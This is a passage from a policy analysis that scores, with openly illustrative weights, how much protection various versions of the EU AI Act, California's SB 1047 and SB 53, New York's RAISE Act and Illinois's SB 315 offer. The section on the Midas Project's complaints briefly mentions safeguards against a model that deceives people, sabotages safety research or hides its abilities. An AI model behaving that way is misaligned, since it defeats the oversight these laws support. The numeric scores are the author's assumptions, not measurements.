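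Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 mattered less than either judgment. At 10^26, c for misuse would be 0.80 and R would be 1.3 instead of 1.5. The test of 10,000 business users might have made up part of the difference.

The final text scores low against misuse despite an R of 1.5. The formula gives it 0.24, and would have given the Parliament's text 0.16, where a law with full coverage, full enforcement and every duty at full strength would get 1. Both scores are low because neither text requires an independent audit and neither covers much of how a company uses a model before release. The largest single improvement the Union could make against misuse would be an audit duty for the upper tier, which at full strength would raise the weighted sum from 0.535 to 0.715.

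### Fundamental rights and energy

The two weight profiles are about catastrophes, but the Parliament's text also named fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, alongside health and safety. An estimate for harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, needs its own list of duties and weights. Security hardly matters here, since only about a third of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought it would reduce bias. The quality of the training data matters a great deal, as does the information given to a company that uses the model to screen job applicants.

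Coverage works differently too. A bank can discriminate with a small model as easily as with a large one, so a threshold set by computation is a poor guide to this risk. The table below again uses illustrative assumptions. The Parliament's coverage is set to 1, models in the upper tier account for half of the harm to rights, and each duty has its own c.

| Duty | Weight | Parliament, strength | Final, strength × coverage |
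|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.5 |
| Data governance | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.1 × 0.8 |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 |
| Registration and disclosure | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.5 × 1 |
| Incident reporting | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.62 | 0.30 |

R is therefore about 0.49 if enforcement is equally good under both texts. The Commission's technical staff are less of an advantage here, because national equality and data protection authorities have long experience with discrimination. R is 0.42 if the upper tier accounts for 30% of the harm to rights, and 0.58 if it accounts for 80%.

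About half of the protection for fundamental rights survives, within the 30% to 60% range given by the clause count. The count is a reasonable guide here, partly because the loss is spread over several duties of similar weight. Data governance accounts for most of the loss. Parliament's position would have required providers to check their data sources for bias, while the final text only requires them to describe what they did, in a document the public doesn't see. For models in the upper tier, the duty to mitigate risk still covers fundamental rights, because the final definition of systemic risk includes them. But the definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market and harm that can spread at scale, so a model that treats one group of applicants unfairly might not meet it.

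The energy rules were weakened more. The Parliament's design duty scores only 0.4, because it had to wait for standards, and the final text's duty to document energy consumption scores 0.1. If the documentation covers 90% of energy use, R is 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.23. Even the documentation duty was a late concession. On November 28 the Council's presidency was still asking governments whether they could accept energy measurements in the codes of practice, and only for models with systemic risk.

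The estimate for rights is the least reliable of the three. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that one can argue that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction in terms. It also warns of "risk hacking", in which companies that are free to choose how they measure a risk choose a method that makes it look small. The warning concerns the Act's classification of AI systems, but the final text also leaves the first assessment of a model's systemic risk to its provider. A provider can count deaths in an accident far more easily than it can measure unfair treatment, so it has more room to play down harm to rights. The table's score of 0.5 for risk mitigation may therefore be too generous.

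## California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, an Assembly committee reworked it in June, and Wiener narrowed it in August before both chambers approved the final text on August 28 and 29. Newsom vetoed it a month later. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, had most of its final structure by July 8, 2025. It had lost several provisions by September 5, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

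The table follows seven provisions through both bills. The July column combines the July 8 text with the changes the Assembly's privacy committee agreed to that month.

| Provision | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | New Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board; an existing agency writes the rules | Attorney general receives reports | Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
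| Fines on developers before any harm | Up to 10% of the model's development cost, 30% for repeat violations | Only for an imminent risk | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | The company's own protocol | The company's own framework |
| Perjury clause | Yes | No | No | No |
| Third-party audit | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | No |
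| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The same, for far fewer incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

### How SB 1047 changed

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) made a developer's duties depend on whether it could make a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude any hazardous capability, such as the ability to help build a weapon of mass destruction. This freed the developer from most of the other duties. A developer that couldn't make the determination had to secure the model's files, keep the ability to shut the model down, and write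 a safety protocol. It also had to test the finished model, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.

The Frontier Model Division would have read the companies' yearly certificates, advised the attorney general on possible violations, accredited auditors and published anonymised incident reports. It could have charged fees to pay for this work.

The first amended version, dated March 20, is the baseline for the estimate below. According to *SB 1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, a developer that made an honest mistake in its safety determination would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped running the model.

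In June, the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption for models with a safety determination. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), also describes a new requirement that, from 2028, developers get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. By June, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It had previously also covered cheaper models that performed as well.

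The August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes. The division's three most important tasks (updating the computation threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) went to the state's Government Operations Agency, and the board overseeing this work grew from five members to nine. Nobody took over the job of reading every certificate and advising the attorney general, who would have received the companies' statements directly.

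"Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in California negligence law. Brookings expected this to bring less rigour and more legal certainty. The final text also required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of its competitors. This test is sensible if most companies are careful, but it gives less protection if they are all rushing to compete.

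Some provisions became stronger between February and August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that Newsom vetoed, required yearly independent audits from 2026, gave auditors access to unredacted material and made companies publish a redacted report. The February text left outside audits to companies' judgment. Whistleblowers gained the right to report an unreasonable risk even if their employer had broken no law. Developers also had to put safeguards in place before using a model internally for anything except training or reasonable evaluation, whereas the February text required safeguards against misuse only before commercial, public or widespread use.

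The list of August deletions does not show these gains. The audit duty in particular gives the passed bill a large advantage over the March text, because audits have a weight of 0.20 in both profiles.

### What remained of enforcement before harm

Brookings wrote that the amendment significantly reduced the bill's protective power because the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Calvin described it as a limit on civil penalties that "still protects public safety". He said courts could still issue injunctions in cases that threatened irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary".

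The final text supports Calvin on what the attorney general could do. It allowed a civil action "for a violation of this chapter". A fine on a developer required a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The court could also grant "Injunctive or declaratory relief" and "Any other relief that the court deems appropriate" without that condition. The earlier claim that the attorney general had to wait for imminent harm before suing is therefore true only of these fines. The required harm was also much smaller than Brookings implied, because any property damage was enough, even if it fell short of the bill's $500 million definition of critical harm.

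As introduced in February 2024, SB 1047 let the attorney general seek a fine without showing harm, but let courts grant an injunction "only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The August amendments reversed this by making fines harder to get and injunctions easier.

This still weakened the bill, because an injunction deters less than a fine. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that proper testing costs $2 million. A developer that skips the tests and loses an injunction case has to run them after all and perhaps pay the state's legal fees. If it expects to get caught only some of the time, skipping the tests is still cheaper. Brookings was therefore right to expect weaker deterrence, though it understated the attorney general's remaining powers.

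Publicity might have made up for some of this. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi argues that the bill's main contribution was transparency, because outsiders could examine a company's protocol and test results, criticise it publicly, and ask for an injunction if the situation was bad enough. Publicity would have worked best on companies that care about their reputations.

### How SB 53 changed

In his veto message, Newsom called for guardrails and said that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July 2025 analysis. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The bill asked companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but set no standard they had to meet.

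The legislature's largest changes after July were to drop the audit duty, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raise the revenue threshold and narrow the definition of an incident. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, and instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

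The bill also gained a requirement. In July, it required a large developer to write, implement and publish its protocol. The enacted text also requires the developer to comply with it. It prohibits false statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September list of changes includes this exemption but not the new duty to comply, a duty that turned out to matter in 2026.

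### Scores

As in the European estimate, full strength means a specific duty that leaves the company little discretion. All scores are illustrative assumptions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for misuse and the second is for harm inside the developer, except in the last column's coverage rows.

| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
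| Testing before release | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Independent audit | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Incident reporting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Security and internal-use controls | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Whistleblowing and disclosure | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Coverage c, misuse | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65, or 0.80 for the duties on all frontier developers |
| Coverage c, harm inside | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80, or 0.90 for the same duties |
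| Enforcement e | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Both versions of SB 1047 score high on testing because they prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The later version used a softer standard of care but had no exemption, so the two scores are close. SB 53 gets 0.3 because it has no such prohibition and lets each company choose its own tests.

The audit in the final SB 1047 scores 0.7 because the company would have chosen and paid the auditor, though under state regulations meant to protect independence. The audit in the July version of SB 53 scores about 0.5 because it would have checked only whether a company followed its own protocol. It also wouldn't have started until 2030, so it would have applied for six of the ten years from 2026, which reduces the score to 0.3. The enacted law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

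The reporting scores combine the deadline with the share of events worth reporting that the definition covers. The March figure assumes that the bill still had February's definition, under which any theft of model files was reportable. The passed version required reporting only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53's scores of 0.6 and 0.1 are based on the earlier estimate of how many events its two definitions would cover.

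SB 1047 required companies to protect their models against sophisticated attackers and to be able to shut a model down. SB 53 requires companies to describe their security practices and follow them, but it doesn't require a shutdown capability.

The coverage figures use the invented companies from the section on thresholds. The March text's clause on models with similar performance would cover Company C, while SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempts Company B from everything except incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the basic transparency report. Coverage for harm inside the developer is higher than under the European rules because SB 1047's duties began before training and SB 53 covers internal use.

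Enforcement is hardest to score. The March version of SB 1047 included a specialist regulator and allowed large fines before any harm occurred. The version the legislature passed dropped both, but kept injunctions and allowed large fines after harm occurred. SB 53 allows fines without any harm, but they are small. For a model that cost $600 million in computation, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $60 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

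| Text | Value V, misuse | Value V, harm inside |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| SB 1047, as passed | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| SB 53, enacted | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Only comparisons between two versions of the same bill measure dilution. Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 instead measures how much of the protection the legislature approved in 2024 it provided in 2025.

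| Comparison | R, misuse | R, harm inside | R, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed ÷ March text | 0.71 (0.4 to 1.0) | 0.83 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.73 and 0.85 |
| SB 53 as enacted ÷ July text | 0.41 (0.2 to 0.7) | 0.37 (0.2 to 0.6) | 0.39 and 0.41 |
| SB 53 as enacted ÷ SB 1047 as passed | 0.27 (0.1 to 0.7) | 0.26 (0.1 to 0.7) | 0.28 and 0.29 |

The ranges come from moving the most debatable scores up or down together. For SB 1047 as passed, e ranges from 0.25 to 0.55 and the audit score from 0.4 to 0.85. For SB 53 as enacted, e ranges from 0.20 to 0.45 and the reporting score from 0.05 to 0.3. The score for the July audit ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, partly because a later legislature could have repealed the audit duty before it started.

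Most of the disagreement about SB 1047's amendments is about e. Someone who accepts Brookings's account might set e at 0.25, which gives an R of 0.44 for misuse, while someone who accepts the sponsors' account might set it at 0.55, which gives 0.97. For harm inside the developer, an e of 0.55 gives an R of 1.14, so the amended bill would have reduced that risk more than the March text. The amendments strengthened the duties, raising the weighted sum for misuse from about 0.63 to 0.75, so the bill lost protection only through coverage and enforcement.

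SB 53 lost more, and the audit duty accounted for less of that loss than its place at the top of the committee's list suggests. When each change is made alone to the July text, dropping the audit removes about 12% of the value against misuse, narrowing the incident definition about 18%, and cutting the fines about 22%. Against harm inside the developer, narrowing the incident definition removes the most value, 28%. An audit that started immediately and checked more than the company's own promises would have been worth much more.

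The comparison between the bills leaves out one duty because the profiles have no row for it. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model, and SB 53 has no similar requirement. Including that duty would lower the 0.27 somewhat.

The veto reduced the value of California's frontier-model legislation more than any amendment did. The legislation's value against misuse fell from 0.24 to zero, and SB 53 later recovered 0.06. Calling SB 53 a diluted SB 1047 treats the vetoed bill as the baseline, as though it could have become law. If Newsom would not have signed any version of SB 1047, the realistic alternative to SB 53 was no law, and all of SB 53's value is a gain.

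### The Midas Project's complaints

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came a month later. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

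OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Calvin, who by then worked for Encode (called Encode Justice when it sponsored SB 53), said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

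SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring a developer's protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail "to allow the developer or a third party to readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. If SB 1047 had become law, an admission that the wording was ambiguous could have been evidence of a violation. SB 53 has no such clause, so the ambiguity works in the company's favour. A reader would not learn of this loss from the committee's list of changes or the table of seven provisions above.

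The second complaint, in September, was about a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI published in May 2026. It sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to assigning each new model a tier in all four categories. The Midas Project found no tiers in the published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and counted at least three violations.

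OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements. This reply is weakest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it conducts under its framework whenever it releases a frontier model, so even if OpenAI did assign the tiers privately, it would still have to explain why the published summaries omit them.

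No court has ruled on either complaint, and both come from a group that campaigns on the issue. Still, outsiders could compare OpenAI's promises with its releases because the law makes companies publish both, which supports giving disclosure a fairly high score. The testing score is only 0.3 because the company chooses the promises and can rewrite them, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

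### What the attorney general has done

In February the attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Rob Bonta's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on other state laws, so SB 53's penalties appear untested.

Other states have acted on the same intrusion without a frontier-model law of their own. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company. General powers like these reduce how much SB 53's enforcement provisions add, since a prosecutor may already be able to pursue a developer after an incident. They are less useful when a developer has skipped a test but nobody has been hurt.

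An e of 0.35 for SB 53 now looks optimistic, though the silence is weak evidence because an investigation could be under way. If e is 0.20, SB 53's value falls to about 15% of SB 1047's under either profile. The maximum fines also suggest a lower e. If a court accepted all three of the September allegations at $1 million each, a company with $30 billion in annual revenue would owe 0.01% of that revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably matter more to such a company, and both depend on groups like the Midas Project continuing to check compliance.

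### Auditors and the Carnegie report

Two other California measures concern the supply of auditors. SB 813 lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers of AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with enrolling AI auditors with the state. Neither replaces the audit duty that SB 53 lost, because a developer can still decline to hire an auditor. If a larger supply of credible auditors raised SB 53's audit score from 0.05 to 0.15, the law's value against misuse would rise from 27% to 29% of SB 1047's. A mandatory audit with a score of 0.5 would raise it to 35%. The supply measures may matter more later, because they would weaken Microsoft's objection in Europe that the auditing market lacks expertise.

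In November 2026, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 co-authors gave a more favourable account of SB 53's purpose. They describe it as a "trust but verify" law. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, the government checks their claims, and later laws can use what everyone has learned. The authors say SB 53 should not be the last word, and that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort the incident reports. (One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives those reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

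More detailed frameworks would address the weakness that the February complaint exposed. If officials or later legislation made companies write requirements that an outsider could check, the testing score might rise from 0.3 to 0.45, and SB 53's value against misuse would increase by almost a fifth without any new duty to test.

The formula counts only the risk that a law reduces directly, so it also leaves out the benefit that the Carnegie authors consider most important. Suppose, for illustration, that evidence gathered under SB 53 makes it ten percentage points more likely that California later adopts a law as strong as SB 1047. That would add 0.1 × 0.24, or about 0.024, to SB 53's value against misuse, an increase of more than a third. The effect could also be negative if having one law reduces the pressure legislators feel to pass another.

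Some evidence so far supports the optimistic view. According to the Carnegie paper, SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, and Illinois added the yearly audit that California had dropped. But a law meant mainly to gather evidence loses a lot when its definition of an incident misses most of the events worth studying, so the September 2025 change to that definition probably did more damage than its 18% and 28% suggest.

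## New York's RAISE Act before and after the governor's amendments

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate (totals summed from the party counts in thezvi's *RTFB*). Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the whole article with text modelled on California's SB 53. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

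The RAISE Act tests the weighting method because one deleted clause looks far more important than the rest. The bill the legislature passed barred companies from deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that removing this ban was the most significant change. The amendments also created a state office, which could improve enforcement despite a 90% cut to the maximum fines.

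### Which version is the baseline

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison, lists an annual audit and a whistleblower section among the provisions the amendments removed. The bill that passed in June 2025, printed as 6953-B in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported at the time that the legislature had already removed both. The audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and the office of Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, thought that existing labor law covered most or all of what the whistleblower section did. An analyst who relied on Cooley's list would wrongly attribute these cuts to the governor.

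This table compares the passed bill with the text of the amendments from the New York State Senate (2026).

| Point | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | Developer must have "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying | Developer describes its mitigations in a framework and must follow it |
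| Meaning of "deploy" | Includes the company's own use, except for training, development and evaluation | Covers only access for third parties |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
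| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available for any violation of the duties | Not mentioned |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

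By a clause count, the amendments look harmless, because the bill gave developers nine duties both before and after them. Six of the original duties survive in some form. The amendments removed the ban, the safeguards duty and a duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. They added a transparency report for each model, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a disclosure statement about the company's ownership.

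The change to the definition of a safety incident matters more than it appears to. Under the passed bill, safety incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft of a model's files, and a critical failure of controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion could well have qualified, but it did not meet California's definition, which the amended law uses.

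The clause on distilled models mainly covered the smaller models that big companies make from their own flagships, because the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. MultiState notes that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which makes the clause look like a way to regulate cheap copies, but the hypothetical Company D, which spent $1 million copying a larger model's skills, is outside both versions.

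### Could anyone prove "unreasonable risk"?

The ban's value depends on whether a developer would expect to lose a case about it. The text does not limit the ban to models that the developer itself "determines" to be too risky, although MultiState describes it that way. Such a condition would have made the ban nearly unenforceable. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argues that the attorney general would have had extraordinary discretion to decide which risks are unreasonable, but the attorney general would have had to convince a court.

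The bill would have helped somewhat with that by requiring developers to keep records that let others repeat their tests, so the state could have had an expert rerun them. But the state would still have had to prove the size of a risk that hadn't yet caused any harm, and the experts in the Delphi study disagreed widely about such risks.

Misuse would have been especially hard to prove. Under the passed bill, harm caused by a human attacker counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The first version, printed in March (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The legislature had therefore weakened the ban against misuse, though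 it kept the ban's wording the same, before the governor deleted it.

A vague standard can still deter companies. A company about to release its main product has more to fear from an injunction that stops the release than from a $10 million fine, so its lawyers might advise more testing even if they expected to win in court. This is a reason to give the ban some credit even if the state would rarely have won a case.

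### What the new office adds

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will receive the incident reports and risk summaries. It can charge large developers for its costs and write rules. California's law gives no agency comparable rulemaking power. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that DIGIT's parent department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade.

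Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September 2026 that the new office had its first full-time employee, though existing department staff were already working on the law. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the state's budget for the law at $10.4 million. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

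DIGIT can do much more to detect violations than to punish them. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or filing false registration details. Only the attorney general can seek the larger fines, and only from companies with revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't. In the earlier example, proper tests cost $2 million, so a first fine of $1 million would be cheaper even if the state caught every violation.

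### Scores

The scores below are illustrative assumptions on the same scale as the California scores, and the coverage figures again use the invented companies. The testing score for the bill as passed includes the release ban.

| | Passed | Amended | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 0.65 | 0.30 | Ban and safeguards duty gone; the company chooses its tests in both versions |
| Independent audit | 0 | 0.05 | The new framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
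| Incident reporting | 0.70 | 0.15 | Same deadline, far fewer events |
| Security and internal-use controls | 0.50 | 0.30 | Safeguards no longer compulsory before internal use |
| Whistleblowing and disclosure | 0.35 | 0.45 | More published; no whistleblower section in either |
| Coverage c, misuse | 0.80 | 0.65 | Company B drops out |
| Coverage c, harm inside | 0.90 | 0.80 | The same |
| Enforcement e | 0.50 | 0.40 | Smaller fines and no express injunctions, partly offset by the office |

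| | Misuse after release | Harm inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value V, passed | 0.184 | 0.203 |
| Value V, amended | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| R | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| R with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Lowest and highest R | 0.2 to 0.95 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

On these assumptions, the amended law keeps a little over a third of the passed bill's value. It has about the same value as SB 53, which is expected because its text was copied from SB 53.

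The range is very wide because it depends on how well the new office and the ban work. At the low end, e is 0.25 for the amended law and 0.55 for the passed bill, and the ban works well. At the high end, e is 0.55 for the amended law and 0.40 for the passed bill, the ban is worthless, and the office uses its power over reporting to make companies disclose near misses, which raises the reporting score to 0.5.

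That last possibility is real, because the amended law says the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", though the phrase is vague. If a court accepted a rule on near misses and nothing else changed, R would rise from 0.36 to 0.50 for harm inside the developer and from 0.35 to 0.43 for misuse. Enforcement alone can't close the gap, because the duties are weaker and reach fewer developers. Even an e of 1 would leave R at about 0.9 under both profiles.

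The coverage scores may be too low. Alston & Bird, another law firm, expected the passed bill to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, all of which earn far more than $500 million a year. If the amended law still covers every company that matters, R is 0.43 for misuse and 0.40 for harm inside the developer. But if a quarter of Company A's 40 points of risk came from small distilled models that the amended law no longer covers, R for misuse would be 0.30.

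### Two ways to include the release ban

Neither weight profile has a row for a release ban, so the estimate above counts the ban as part of the testing duty, on the reasoning that a test matters most when a bad result stops the release. Without the ban and the safeguards duty, the passed bill would score about 0.35 on testing. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* supports a score close to the amended law's 0.30. It quotes a lawyer who sees "a lot of similarities" between the old safety protocol and the new framework.

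The alternative is a multiplier. In the earlier example on outside testing, a clause that forbade release until the developer had fixed the problem raised the share of dangerous releases stopped from 40% to 72%, which is 1.8 times as many. If p is the share of cases in which the state could prove an unreasonable risk, the testing score is

0.35 × (1 + 0.8 × p)

| Treatment of the ban | Testing score, passed bill | R, misuse | R, harm inside |
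|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the testing duty | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Multiplier, p = 1 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Multiplier, p = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Multiplier, p = 0 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The choice between the two treatments barely matters if the state could always prove its case. R changes by about ten points for misuse and three for harm inside the developer depending on whether it could. The ban accounts for only part of the loss. Deleting the ban and the safeguards duty, with no other change, removes 23% of the passed bill's value against misuse. Weaker enforcement removes 20%, the higher threshold for developers 19%, and the narrower incident definition 18%. For harm inside the developer, the narrower incident definition removes 31% and deleting the ban only 7%.

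The profiles partly build this in, because they cap testing at 0.35 of the weight. Someone who thinks the rest of the bill was paperwork without the ban would reject that cap. The profile for harm inside the developer also gives testing only 0.10 because it assumes a test is due at release, but the passed bill's rules applied before the company used the model itself. Raising that weight to 0.25 and shrinking the others in proportion changes the result only from 0.36 to 0.35.

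### The bill before the June vote

The March 2025 version is an alternative baseline. It required the annual audit of every duty, including the ban, and protected whistleblowers who were contractors, advisers or corporate officers. It also required a safety protocol specific enough for a third party to check. The lack of a similar requirement in SB 53 helped OpenAI in its first dispute under that law. The maximum fine for a first violation was 5% of what the company had spent on computation for its frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations. For Company A, which spent $1.6 billion, the maximum first fine would have fallen from $80 million in March to $10 million in June and $1 million after the amendments.

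If the March text scores 0.70 for testing, 0.65 for audits and 0.80 for whistleblowing and disclosure, with an e of 0.60 and everything else as in the passed bill, its value is 0.32 against misuse and 0.34 against harm inside the developer. The amended law keeps about a fifth of that value. Slightly more than half of the loss happened before the June vote. Most commentary is about the loss from the governor's amendments, probably because the deleted ban was more newsworthy than a committee's reprint of the bill.

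### What Illinois's audit duty would add

Illinois's SB 315 is close to New York's amended law with an audit requirement added. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits. Under the Illinois law, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

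The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, as the audit in SB 53's July text would have, so 0.5 is a reasonable score. The ban on a financial interest helps, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor. The one-year delay removes a tenth of the audit's value over ten years, which lowers the score to 0.45.

| New York's amended law | R, misuse | R, harm inside |
|---|---|---|
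| As enacted | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| With Illinois's audit duty | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| With the audit duty, and e raised to 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

That duty alone would raise the law's value by about a third under either profile. The last row includes the audit's effect on enforcement, since DIGIT and the attorney general would learn of more violations through the audit.

If restoring the release ban instead added 0.30 to the testing score, R would be 0.50 against misuse, slightly higher than with the audit, but only 0.41 against harm inside the developer. With the multiplier, the ban scores higher than the audit against misuse only if the state could prove an unreasonable risk in at least 95% of cases. A legislator who could restore only one of the two should probably choose the audit.

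New York would gain less than this in practice, because Illinois will already require the same companies to have an audit, and their frameworks apply to the same models. New York could add a regulator entitled to the full report and a second prosecutor able to act on it. A New York duty would also provide a backup if the Illinois one no longer applied. A later Illinois legislature could repeal it, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, companies can comply with a substantially equivalent federal audit rule instead.

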